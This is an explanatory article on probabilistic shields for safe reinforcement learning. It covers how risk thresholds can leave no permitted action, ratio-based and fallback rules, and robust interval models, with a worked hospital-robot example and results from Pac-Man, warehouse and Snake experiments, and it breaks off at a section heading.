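# Shields built on uncertain models, and what they do when no action is safe enough

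## What a probabilistic shield computes and why its allowed set can be empty

A shield is a software component that sits between an agent, such as a robot or a program that learns by trial and error, and its environment. Before each step, the shield uses a model of the environment to check the possible actions against a safety requirement, and blocks those that fail. Most work on shields comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions, collects rewards and gradually settles on a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Such an agent may have to try a dangerous action before it can learn that the action is dangerous. Penalizing accidents makes them rarer but doesn't guarantee safety, so a shield is added to provide that guarantee.

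A robot carries parcels along a hospital corridor that it shares with patients and staff, and it must never hit anyone. At every step, the shield gives the learning algorithm a list of actions it may choose from, called the allowed set. When someone is close, the list might contain only "wait". Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) call this pre-shielding in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey for *Communications of the ACM*. Under post-shielding, the algorithm picks an action first, and the shield replaces it if it fails the check. Both arrangements need at least one action that passes. Sometimes none does, so the allowed set is empty. The robot still has to do something, because even standing still in a corridor is an action with its own risk.

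### Shields that tolerate no risk

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that forbids every action from which a violation could follow. The paper treats the situation as a game in which the environment picks the next observation, the system picks an action, and the system loses if play ever enters an unsafe state. The environment's possible moves come from an abstraction, a coarse description that must cover everything the real environment can do and contains no probabilities. Solving the game gives the winning region, which is the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions that keep play inside that region.

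Their water-tank example shows how far ahead such a shield has to plan. A 100-litre tank must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield prevents the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres could add six litres before the valve can close again, and if nothing flows out, the tank would reach 100 litres, which counts as a violation.

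This shield cannot run out of actions. For every state in the winning region and every observation the environment may produce, at least one action leads back into the region. A robot that starts inside and takes only permitted actions therefore always has another permitted action. This guarantee depends on the abstraction being correct. Alshiekh and colleagues show that their system can reach an unsafe state only after the environment has done something the abstraction ruled out. Their construction counts any such departure as a win for the system, so from then on the shield permits every action and gives no warning that the model is wrong.

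The no-risk standard is almost impossible to meet in the hospital corridor. If the model lets people do anything, a visitor can walk into a stationary robot, so no state with a visitor nearby belongs to the winning region. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classical shield blocks any action with a positive probability of later harm, and so may block most actions. Könighofer and colleagues observe that if no safe action exists, there is formally no shield to compute, and the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements where possible.

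A probabilistic shield permits a small, controlled risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests the effect on a simulated drone that delivers packages among buildings while wind pushes it off course with a probability of 5%. The shield looks 20 steps ahead and tolerates a risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. With zero tolerance, the drone learns to fly around a building and earns a lower final reward. With either of the other settings, it flies between the buildings, only a little further from the walls than a drone without a shield. It also learns faster than with zero tolerance or no shield. Lower tolerances led to fewer crashes during training. The experiment used a single small grid world, so the ranking may not carry over to a setting such as a hospital.

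### Risk, threshold and allowed set

A probabilistic shield usually uses a Markov decision process (MDP) as its model. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state s and action a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Some states, such as a collision, are unsafe.

The risk of an action is the probability of violating the safety requirement after taking that action and then acting as safely as possible. The shield computes this risk over a limited number of future steps, the horizon h. Könighofer and colleagues explain that without this limit, an event with a very low probability at any moment would eventually happen with probability one, so the shield would again forbid nearly every action. They suggest setting the horizon to the mission time, the expected battery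 life or the time that a safety procedure requires.

Write V(s, h) for the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps, and R(s, a, h) for the risk of action a. If s is unsafe, V(s, h) = 1. If s is safe, V(s, 0) = 0, and for every larger horizon

R(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, h − 1), with the sum over all next states s′,

V(s, h) = the minimum of R(s, a, h) over all actions a.

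The calculation starts at horizon 0 and works upwards, and its cost grows linearly with the number of states, of actions and of steps. The shield then compares each risk with a threshold θ, the largest risk at which it still allows an action:

Allowed(s) = { a : R(s, a, h) ≤ θ }.

A toy version of the corridor has three states: clear, close (a person is within reach) and collision. The probabilities are invented and, for now, treated as exact.

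| State | Action | Next: clear | Next: close | Next: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | drive | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| clear | wait | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| close | drive | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| close | slow | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| close | wait | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Over one step the lowest risk is 0 in the clear state and 0.02 in the close state. Over two steps, waiting next to a person has a risk of 0.02 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.032, and waiting in a clear corridor has 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002. Over three steps the risk of waiting next to a person is 0.02 + 0.38 × 0.002 + 0.60 × 0.032 = 0.03996. The same calculation for every action in the close state gives:

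| Horizon | drive | slow | wait | Allowed set at θ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.0400 | 0.0200 | slow, wait |
| 2 | 0.1060 | 0.0480 | 0.0320 | slow, wait |
| 3 | 0.1108 | 0.0539 | 0.0400 | wait |
| 4 | 0.1150 | 0.0588 | 0.0459 | wait |
| 5 | 0.1189 | 0.0631 | 0.0508 | empty |

With a three-step horizon exactly one action passes. With five steps none does, though the corridor and the person are the same as before.

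The threshold applies separately at each decision, so the total risk over several decisions can exceed it. Könighofer and colleagues describe a chain of four steps in which action A never fails, action B fails with probability 0.1, and the probability of failure must stay at or below 0.1. This kind of shield permits B at each step because the agent could always choose A from then on. An agent that picks B all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* knowingly accepts this. A shield that tracked earlier risks would restrict the agent's later choices even if those risks had caused no failure. A shield that ruled out B altogether would follow a principle that, in other models, blocks every action even though safe policies exist.

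### Danger, bad luck and thin data

The simplest cause of an empty set is that the robot is in a dangerous situation. Suppose someone switches it on during a crowded shift change, with people pressing past on both sides. If even the safest action carries a 20% chance of contact, a threshold of 0.05 rules out every action, even though the model and the calculation are correct. More data would only confirm the 20% figure. Theoretical work often assumes that this case doesn't occur. Heck and colleagues assume that at least one policy meets the safety threshold from the initial state. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on agents that learn from recorded data, makes the stronger assumption that some action always meets the threshold, then adds a separate rule for states where, in practice, none does.

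The set can also become empty when the model is exact, the robot started somewhere safe and it has taken only permitted actions since. This can happen in the toy corridor. In the clear state, driving has a five-step risk of 0.80 × 0.0085 + 0.20 × 0.0459, or about 0.016, which is well below the threshold. With probability 0.2, a person then appears and the robot enters the close state. The shield again computes the risk over the next five steps, and the lowest risk of any action is now 0.0508. This is above the threshold, so no action is allowed.

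Part of the explanation is that the horizon moves with the robot. From the clear corridor, the calculation covered only four steps after the person's arrival and gave a risk of 0.0459, but on arrival it covers five. The other part is that risk is an average over next states, so an action with a small chance of leading to a terrible state can still fall under the threshold. An action with a 2% chance of leading to certain collision has a risk of only 0.02. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues avoids this problem while its abstraction holds, because it blocks every action that might leave the winning region. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in its definition that an agent under the shield may still reach a state where no action qualifies, because the restriction is probabilistic and memoryless. Reaching such a state doesn't violate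 the shield's guarantee, because the designer chose to tolerate some risk.

The probabilities so far have been exact, but a real robot has to estimate them. With too little data, the allowed set can be empty even when some action is safe enough. This happens when the shield counts uncertainty against each action, as a robust shield does by computing risk with the worst model consistent with the data. Suppose the robot has waited next to people twenty times without a collision. If the true collision probability were 0.139 per wait, the robot would still have about a one in twenty chance of avoiding any collision, since 0.861²⁰ ≈ 0.05. At 95% confidence, the data are therefore consistent with a one-step risk of 0.139, nearly three times the threshold, although the true risk in the toy corridor is 0.02.

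The bound falls below 0.05 only after 59 waits without a collision, and that covers one action in one state over one step. If the true collision probability is 0.02, the robot has only about a 30% chance of completing 59 waits without a collision. Interval estimates of the transition probabilities can empty a shield's allowed set in this way, and so can bounds on the disturbances that push a continuously moving robot off its course. A shield that uses a single best estimate can also end up with an empty set if that estimate happens to be too high.

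### Error that grows with the horizon

A shield may have no action it can allow even when its model estimates each step well, because it chains many estimates together and their errors accumulate. How fast the error grows depends on the distance between the true model and the estimated one. This can be measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If the two models are within ε of each other by this measure for every state and action, then the probability of any event at the next step, such as "the person comes closer", differs between them by at most ε.

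Let P and V be the transition probabilities and lowest risks in the true model, and Q and W their counterparts in the estimated one. The claim is that V(s, k) and W(s, k) differ by at most kε for every state s and every horizon k. At k = 0 they are equal: both are 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in a safe one. Now suppose that the claim holds for k − 1 steps. For any action in a safe state, the difference between the two risks is

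Σ P · V − Σ Q · W = Σ (P − Q) · V + Σ Q · (V − W),

where V and W stand for the lowest risks over the remaining k − 1 steps. The first sum on the right is at most ε in size. V lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest when V equals 1 exactly on the next states to which P gives more probability than Q, and there it equals the total variation distance. The second sum is an average of gaps that are each at most (k − 1)ε. Together they make kε. If the risk of every action shifts by at most kε, then so does the smallest of them, which proves the claim. Over the whole horizon the safety probability can change by at most hε.

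Take ε = 0.002 and h = 100. The model misplaces at most two thousandths of the probability at each step, which is very accurate for a model of people in a corridor. The bound is still 0.2, four times a threshold of 0.05. A shield that adds this bound to every computed risk will reject every action, even one with a computed risk of zero. To bring the bound down to 0.05, the designer must either cut the horizon to 25 steps or reduce the error per step to 0.0005, and even then no room remains for any actual risk.

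A tighter bound on the error helps the corridor only slightly. Results of this type are known in reinforcement learning as the simulation lemma. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) point out a flaw in the usual step-by-step proof, which lets the model misplace another ε of probability at every step until the total exceeds 1. They instead track the overlap between the two models, meaning the share of probability on which the models still agree. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap, so after h steps it is at least (1 − ε)ʰ, and the two safety probabilities differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ʰ. For the corridor, this lowers the bound from 0.2 to 0.181, still more than three and a half times the threshold. The improvement matters at much longer horizons. At 1,000 steps the simple bound is 2, which gives no information about a probability,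 while the overlap bound is about 0.86.

No general argument can give a tighter bound. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the same bound for Markov chains, which are MDPs without a choice of actions, and give an example that attains it. In the example, failure never happens from one state and happens with probability ε at each step from the other. The probabilities of failure from the two states differ by only ε after one step, but by 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ within k steps. For the robot, this is the difference between a corridor where nobody ever steps in front of it and one where somebody does so once in 500 steps, which are hard to tell apart from a short record of driving.

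But the bound covers the worst pair of models, and a given pair may be much closer together. In a weather model, Bian and Abate compute a probability of 0.365437 that two consecutive days of rain fall within three days. Their theorem guarantees that this figure is within 0.003 of the exact answer. The exact answer is 0.365845, so the actual error is about a seventh of the bound. The bound is also smaller for runs that tend to end early. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) proves a version in which each step adds ε multiplied by the probability that the run is still going. For a robot that usually reaches its ward after 30 steps, this bound is far smaller than one that counts ε for all 100 steps.

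The definition of closeness matters too, particularly when a model lumps many similar states together. Bian and Abate examine a weaker definition from earlier work, which compares only the total probabilities of groups of related states. For any ε above zero, they construct two states that count as ε-close under this definition, even though one is certain to reach a given target within two steps and the other has no chance of doing so. A designer who checks a corridor model only against the weaker definition therefore cannot rely on the hε bound.

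### The same empty set each time

The shield returns the same empty list whatever the cause. If the lowest computed risk is 0.06, the robot's true risk may be 0.06, or it may be 0.01 with 0.05 added to allow for what the designer does not know. Comparing the total with θ does not distinguish these two cases, even though they call for different remedies.

If the danger is real, the robot needs whichever action gets it out, and more data about the corridor won't help. This is true whether the robot started in danger or got there by bad luck, though a designer who often sees the second case may want to re-examine the actions that led to it. If the problem is too little data, the robot needs more observations, but a shield that blocks every action also blocks the experience that would narrow the estimates. If the problem is accumulated error, the shield needs a more accurate model or a shorter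 horizon. However, shortening the horizon can make the shield less strict. In the toy corridor, the shield lets the robot roll slowly past a person when the horizon is two steps, but not when it is three.

Also calculating each action's risk under the most favourable model that the data allow would recover part of the lost information. If every action's risk is still above θ, the danger is real, provided that the true model is among those considered. This condition is important because, as Könighofer and colleagues stress, a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model, and a shield cannot prevent harm from something safety-relevant that the model leaves out.

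Designers have responded to an empty set in three ways. Some change the risk threshold so that at least one action passes. Others keep the threshold but permit the action with the lowest computed risk, possibly along with others with nearly the same risk. A third group treats the empty set as evidence that the model is wrong.

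## A threshold measured against the safest available action

A shield can avoid an empty allowed set by comparing each action with the safest one available instead of with a fixed number. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Shielded Decision-Making in MDPs*, give the reason for doing so: some states are more dangerous than others whatever the agent does, and a shield that disabled every decision there would bring the system to a halt. Their shield has one setting, a number δ between 0 and 1. In the published version of the work, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, define the allowed set as

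Allowed(s) = { a : δ · R(s, a, h) ≤ V(s, h) },

where V(s, h) is the lowest risk of any action in state s. If δ is above zero, an action may be at most 1/δ times as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 only the safest action passes, or several if they tie. With δ = 0 every action passes.

This set always contains at least one action. A state has finitely many actions, so one of them has the lowest risk, V(s, h). Since δ is at most 1 and a risk is never negative, δ · V(s, h) ≤ V(s, h), so the set includes that action. This holds regardless of the model's quality, so a shield whose risk estimates are badly wrong still permits whichever action it ranks as safest.

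Jansen and colleagues prove that the shielded MDP has no deadlocks, which are states with no available action, exactly when the original MDP has none. They also prove that the shield leaves the lowest achievable risk in every state unchanged, because it never removes the safest action. A designer can therefore compute the shield for each state separately, without knowing which actions it blocks in other states.

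An absolute threshold doesn't guarantee that the agent will always have an allowed action. The same paper considers a stricter shield that assumes the agent will make the worst possible choices after each action, and blocks every action whose risk is then above a fixed limit. The limit would hold whatever the agent did later. But the paper warns that such a shield may block every action in some states and may restrict the agent too much elsewhere.

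### Ratio or difference, risk or safety

The published paper defines δ as a ratio, but its introduction describes δ as a difference, with the shield blocking any action that raises the probability of a violation by more than δ above the lowest possible. The introduction also says that a high δ makes the shield stricter. That is true of the ratio but not of the difference, so the ratio is probably what was intended.

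The 2018 preprint also uses a ratio, but a ratio of probabilities of staying safe. Jansen and colleagues there permit an action if its probability of staying safe is at least δ times the best available. The two rules look alike, but they permit very different risks. For δ = 0.5, the highest risks they allow are:

| Lowest risk available | Ratio of risks (2020) | Ratio of safety probabilities (2018) |
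|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

With δ close to 1, the preprint's rule works almost like a fixed margin. At δ = 0.95, it allows risks up to 0.05, 0.069 and 0.43 in the same three cases. The same value of δ would give different shields in the preprint and published versions. Later work on online shielding uses the published form.

### Strict in safe places, lenient in dangerous ones

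In the toy corridor, the robot's five-step risks next to a person were 0.0508 for waiting, 0.0631 for rolling slowly and 0.1189 for driving. The absolute threshold of 0.05 rules out all three actions. The ratio rule with δ = 0.5 allows risks up to about 0.10, so the robot may wait or roll slowly. With δ = 0.9, it may only wait.

But δ = 0.9 also stops the robot from driving in an empty corridor. Over five steps, waiting there has a risk of about 0.012 and driving about 0.016. Both are far below 0.05, but driving exceeds the ratio rule's limit of about 0.0136.

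In dangerous places the rule is too permissive. During the crowded shift change, when even the safest action has a 20% chance of contact, δ = 0.5 allows actions with a 40% chance. Once the lowest risk reaches δ, the limit is at least 1 and the shield blocks nothing. Jansen and colleagues note that the designer can let δ depend on the lowest risk in each state and require the safest action in critical situations. That would fix the problem, but the designer would then have to decide at what risk a situation becomes critical, which amounts to choosing an absolute threshold.

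Like an absolute threshold, the ratio does not limit the risk of a whole run. Heck and colleagues describe an agent that twice chooses whether to accept or avoid a hazard of 0.1, and then must face a final hazard of 0.1. At each choice, accepting has a risk of 0.19 and the lowest possible risk is 0.1, so a shield with δ = 0.5 permits accepting. An agent that accepts both times fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is more than twice the lowest risk and exceeds the overall limit of 0.2 that they set for the example.

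They prove that for any δ and any overall limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the shield allows a series of choices that no safe policy would make. In other MDPs, it blocks a choice even though every policy consistent with the agent's behaviour so far is safe. They therefore list δ as hard to tune. In the 2018 preprint, they said that learning under the shield would be safe overall, but in the published version they warn that a series of bad choices may still violate the requirement with high probability.

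### What errors in a learned model do to the ratio

This shield calculates risks using a learned model of the other agents. Jansen and colleagues call the agent under the shield's control the avatar and the others adversaries. All of them move along the edges of a graph, such as the corridors of a building. The researchers watch each adversary in small training arenas and count how often it takes each edge, keeping separate counts for each zone the avatar can be in, such as near or far, north or south. They use the share of times an adversary took an edge as its probability of taking that edge.

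This assumes that an adversary behaves the same way wherever the avatar stands within a zone, but it lets the model work with less data and transfer to larger maps. The researchers collect data until more would no longer change the model significantly. The preprint adds that Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability, can give an upper limit on the data required. The shield then uses the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities.

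Estimating probabilities from observed frequencies causes trouble when the lowest risk is near zero. Suppose the designers of the hospital robot have watched 200 people pass a doorway without turning back. The model gives turning back a probability of zero, so an action that is dangerous only if someone turns back has a risk of zero. The ratio rule then blocks a second action with a risk of 0.008. When the next person does turn back, the estimate becomes 1/201, or about 0.005. At δ = 0.5 the limit rises to about 0.01, and the second action passes. The shield has become more lenient because the safest action now looks more dangerous.

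Jansen and colleagues mention softmax as another way to turn counts into probabilities. It never gives a probability of exactly zero, but the limit would still depend heavily on small estimates.

Allowing for model uncertainty can also make the shield more lenient. If the lowest risk is 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 0.02. Adding 0.05 to every risk because the model may be wrong raises the lowest risk to 0.06 and the limit to 0.12, so an action with an original risk of 0.07 now passes. Under an absolute threshold, the same allowance would block more actions. Under a fixed additive margin, such as the κ in the fallback of *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it would change nothing, because both sides of the comparison would rise by 0.05.

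The shield looks only ten steps ahead, partly to limit how much model error accumulates and partly to keep the model small enough to analyse. If every action had a risk of one over an unlimited horizon, an absolute threshold would block them all and the ratio rule would permit them all.

### Accepting more risk when progress stalls

A strict δ can leave an agent stuck, like the robot that may not drive in an empty corridor. To prevent this, Jansen and colleagues propose iterative weakening, which uses a separate measure of the agent's progress towards its goal. When progress stalls, the shield lowers δ by a small amount ε to allow more actions, then restores the earlier value once progress resumes. The shield stores the risks it has calculated in a table, so changing δ doesn't require recalculating them.

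Lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.75 works well for the robot in the empty corridor, letting it drive at a risk of 0.016. But suppose a patient is standing beside the robot. At δ = 0.9 the robot may only wait, so it makes no progress. With the patient in the same place, lowering δ to 0.8 lets the robot roll slowly past, and lowering it to 0.4 lets the robot drive at full speed, with a five-step collision risk of 0.119.

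The preprint argues for counting progress because standing still can itself lead to a violation, so safety may require the agent to move. The published version adds that taking small risks early may make exploration more efficient and limit risk in the long run. Both arguments justify more risk only where delay leads to harm. A designer who knows that it does can build this into the safety requirement, for instance by counting a late delivery of urgent medicine as a violation. The computed risk of waiting would then include that harm.

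Without such a link, lack of progress is a poor reason to accept more risk. The robot may have stopped because the shield is too cautious or because someone is in the way, and measuring progress does not show which. In a crowded corridor, someone is more likely to be in the way, so the shield would often be weakened where a collision is most likely. Other designs adjust the threshold according to observed safety, which is at least related to the danger.

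The preprint also describes a more selective method. Jansen and colleagues identify sets of blocked actions that separate the agent from states where it would have made more progress. They require the shield to permit at least one action from each set, and choose the actions that fall short of the shield's limit by the smallest total amount. The designer can then see which extra risks the shield allows and which goals they serve. Lowering δ instead permits every action that meets the new limit, whether or not it helps. The published version keeps iterative weakening but omits the selective method.

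### Pac-Man and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts try to catch it. The player earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for collecting them all, and lost 1 point for each step and 500 for being caught. The learner was simple even for its time. It evaluated moves by the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

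| Maze size | Ghosts | Win rate, no shield | Win rate, shield | Score, no shield | Score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.84 | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.40 | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −129 | 340 |

The shield helped greatly against one ghost. Against four, the learner never won with or without the shield, but its score was still higher with it, which the paper attributes to the shield often rescuing Pac-Man. The 2018 preprint reports a smaller gain for a 9 × 7 maze with one ghost, from 0.08 to 0.52 in training, so the exact size of the effect is somewhat uncertain.

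The researchers attribute the losses in the larger mazes to the ten-step horizon, which they say is too short to keep several ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. To save time, the shield also computes the risk from each ghost separately and then combines the results, which may have contributed to the losses. When Pac-Man is caught between two ghosts in a corridor, it could escape either ghost alone, so both separate risks can be low even though it cannot escape the pair. The lemma guarantees only that Pac-Man always has a permitted move, not that any permitted move is safe.

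The second experiment used a warehouse where fork-lift trucks collect packages and take them to an exit. Each collision deducted 500 points from the score. All the trucks had to pass through the crowded area near the exit, so the shield covered only the crossings closest to the exit. The learner's win rate was 0.16 without a shield, 0.31 with two shielded crossings, 0.59 with four and 0.71 with eight, and the average score rose from −186 to 420. Shielding more than eight crossings made little difference. For a hospital robot, this suggests starting with the junctions where people and robots meet most often.

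Both experiments compare a shield with no shield, so they don't show whether the ratio rule is better than an absolute threshold with a fallback. All the shields also used iterative weakening, and the results don't show how much it contributed or how many collisions it caused.

### Computing the risks on the way to the next decision

The shield for the largest Pac-Man maze took about five and a half hours to compute on a single processor core, because it covered states the player might never visit. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) computes the risks during the run instead. An agent in a corridor often has nothing to decide until it reaches the next junction. While a hospital robot drives to the junction, an online shield would work out where people might be when it arrives. For each way the robot could turn, the shield would then compute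 the probability of a collision over a fixed number of further steps.

Each result is an average over the situations the robot might find when it arrives. If there is a 10% chance that someone will be standing around the corner, and turning left would then have a risk of 0.3, the shield records a risk of 0.03. That figure is reasonable while the robot is on its way, but far too low if it arrives and finds the person there. Könighofer and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation whenever another agent makes a decision and enough time remains. The transition probabilities stay the same, so the shield can reuse much of the earlier calculation.

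The method was tested on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a snake through a maze to collect apples and loses by colliding. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second in every measured case. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average but about three seconds in the worst case, and looking close to 30 steps ahead took more than ten seconds on average. Computation time grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the shield might not finish before the agent reaches its next decision.

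An extended version, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), restricts the method to settings where the agent can do something else, such as wait, until the calculation is complete. A hospital robot may not have a safe way to wait. If it reaches a junction before the shield finishes the calculation, it is in much the same position as when the allowed set is empty, except that it has no computed risks to compare.

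When the calculation finishes, the shield normally applies the ratio rule, so at least one option passes. The 2020 paper warns that a fixed threshold may leave the agent with no permitted option, but proposes no remedy. The 2022 version adds a fallback. With an absolute threshold θ, the shield permits every option whose risk is at most θ. If there is none, it sets δ = 1, which leaves no margin and permits only the safest option. The introduction to the published Pac-Man paper had already suggested falling back on the safest action when none was suitable, although that situation cannot arise under the ratio rule.

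The combined rule avoids the main weaknesses of the ratio rule. With θ = 0.05 and a lowest risk of zero, the robot may take any action with a risk up to 0.05, so it can drive in an empty corridor. With a lowest risk of 0.4, it must take the safest action, whereas the ratio rule with δ = 0.5 would let it choose one with a risk of 0.8. However, the robot's options change abruptly at the threshold. If the lowest risk is 0.049, the robot may take any action with a risk up to 0.05, but if the lowest risk is 0.051, it must take the safest action. Estimation error can easily cause a difference of that size. The rule also sets no upper limit on the risk of the fallback action.

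The Snake experiments give little evidence about how the fallback performs in serious danger. In the first experiment, the shield allowed only the corridors with the highest safety value from the start. The agent never lost through a collision during training, and afterwards won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an agent without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues then trained neural-network agents with absolute thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5. The stricter threshold led to slightly lower rewards during training because it kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a small risk of collision. With a shield of θ = 0.01 kept in place after training, the snakes never lost through a collision. Either the fallback was rarely used, or it could avoid a collision whenever it was.

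The agents did worse once the researchers removed the shield. Among agents rewarded for reckless play, the one trained without a shield won 870 of 1,000 unshielded games, and the one trained behind a shield with θ = 0.01 won 698. Penalizing every blocked action during training raised the latter figure to 776. With the shield back on, all the agents won between 906 and 925 games. An agent that trains behind a shield may never learn which actions are dangerous, so permitting every action when none meets the threshold would be especially risky for it.

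## A shield computed from a fixed set of data

The Pac-Man shield treated observed frequencies as true probabilities, so an action with no recorded failures counted as harmless however rarely anyone had tried it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, adds an allowance for risks that the data cannot rule out. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything out before it goes into service. The hospital robot would learn from a log of journeys made under an earlier controller, which the paper calls the baseline policy.

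Besides the log, the designer must specify which states are unsafe, which are targets (such as the ward), and which next states each action can lead to. The log then supplies only the probabilities. The designer has to list the possible next states because a log cannot show that a transition never happens. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, explain that without such a list, or at least a lower limit on the transition probabilities, no finite amount of data can give a general guarantee over an unlimited horizon.

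### From counts to intervals

Suppose the robot took action a in state s on n recorded occasions, and k of them led to a particular next state. The observed frequency k/n is probably near the true probability. Hoeffding's inequality says how near: with probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by at most

η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

Here δ is the chance that the interval does not contain the true value, and is unrelated to the ratio δ in the Pac-Man shield. The half-width η depends only on the number of trials and the chosen δ, and for a fixed δ, quadrupling the number of trials halves η.

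The inequality requires independent trials from a distribution that stays the same. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use the same kind of interval and explain why a log of whole journeys can meet this requirement. In an MDP the next state depends only on the current state and action, so each visit to a state-action pair counts as a separate trial. This reasoning fails if the log mixes quiet nights with busy mornings and the robot's state doesn't include the time of day.

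A model has many transitions, and the shield needs all their intervals to be correct at once. By the union bound, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances. Galesloot and colleagues therefore divide a total error probability of 0.1 equally among the transitions. With 800 transitions, each gets δ = 0.000125. For an action with 200 trials, this increases η from 0.087 to 0.156. η grows slowly with the number of transitions because δ appears inside a logarithm. As printed, the formula in Suilen and colleagues divides the half-width itself by the number of transitions, which would make the intervals narrower in larger models. This is probably a slip, since only dividing the error probability gives the guarantee they state.

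Galesloot and colleagues add between one and nine imaginary observations of every possible next state, depending on the experiment, so the interval isn't centred exactly on k/n. This raises the estimated probability of rare failures and lowers that of common ones. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency, so it doesn't strictly cover the shifted interval, though the shift becomes negligible as data accumulate.

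Together the intervals form an interval MDP, in which each transition probability is known only to lie between two bounds. Every possible transition keeps a lower bound of at least 0.00000001, so even the worst case cannot give it probability zero. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes this route from confidence intervals to a robust model. It calls the result "probably approximately correct" because the guarantee holds with a chosen probability and up to a chosen error.

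### The worst case and its guarantee

The shield now computes risk as before, except that the least favourable probabilities within the intervals replace the exact ones. With V = 1 in unsafe states and V = 0 in target states, the equations for every other state are

R(s, a) = the largest value of Σ P(s′) · V(s′) over all distributions P that fit the intervals for s and a,

V(s) = the minimum of R(s, a) over all actions a.

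The paper writes the same calculation in terms of the probability of staying safe, with maximum and minimum swapped. It sets no horizon. The requirement is to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state, so a robot that never arrives also violates the requirement.

To find the worst distribution, the shield can give every next state its lower bound, then assign the remaining probability to the riskiest states first, up to each state's upper bound. Suppose the estimates for waiting next to a person are 0.38 for a clear corridor, 0.60 for a person still close and 0.02 for a collision, each with a half-width of 0.05. The lower bounds are 0.33, 0.55 and practically zero, which leaves 0.12 to assign. The collision gets 0.07, its upper bound, and the close state gets the remaining 0.05. If the risk is 0.10 from the close state and 0.02 from the clear one, waiting has an estimated risk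 of about 0.088 and a worst-case risk of about 0.137.

The recursion does this separately for every state and action, so it assumes that all the estimates are wrong in the harmful direction at once. This makes the result more pessimistic than the data usually warrant, especially on long journeys.

With probability at least 0.9, the true model lies inside the intervals. It is then one of the candidates, so no action's true risk can exceed its worst-case risk, and any action whose worst-case risk is below θ also has a true risk below θ. The 0.9 is a probability over possible logs, so if one drew many logs of the same size, at least nine in ten would give a shield for which this guarantee holds. As before, the threshold does not bound the risk of a whole run.

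The theorem holds only if the threshold is feasible, meaning that every state has an action that meets it. Galesloot and colleagues write that otherwise the requirement cannot be satisfied and no shield exists. But they test feasibility in the interval model, so a safe corridor can fail the test just because the earlier controller seldom drove there.

### The fallback margin

In a state where no action passes, the shield finds the action whose risk is closest to the threshold, which is the least risky one, and permits it along with every action whose risk is within κ of it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states the rule as a formula, which in terms of risk reads

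Allowed(s) = { a : R(s, a) ≤ V(s) + κ }, if no action meets θ.

The theorem's guarantee that a permitted action has a risk below θ no longer applies in these states, and neither does the paper's later result that its learning algorithm produces only actions that meet the threshold. If the true model is inside the intervals, each action's true risk is still no greater than its worst-case risk, so a fallback action's risk is at most V(s) + κ. This bound is useful when V(s) is 0.09 but almost uninformative when V(s) is 0.95. The fallback also doesn't guarantee that the permitted action is the safest one under the true model.

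The full guarantee holds in any state where at least one action passes, even if the robot may later reach a state where none does. The recursion already includes the risk in those later states, and the fallback always leaves the least risky action available there.

### Three actions and one empty set

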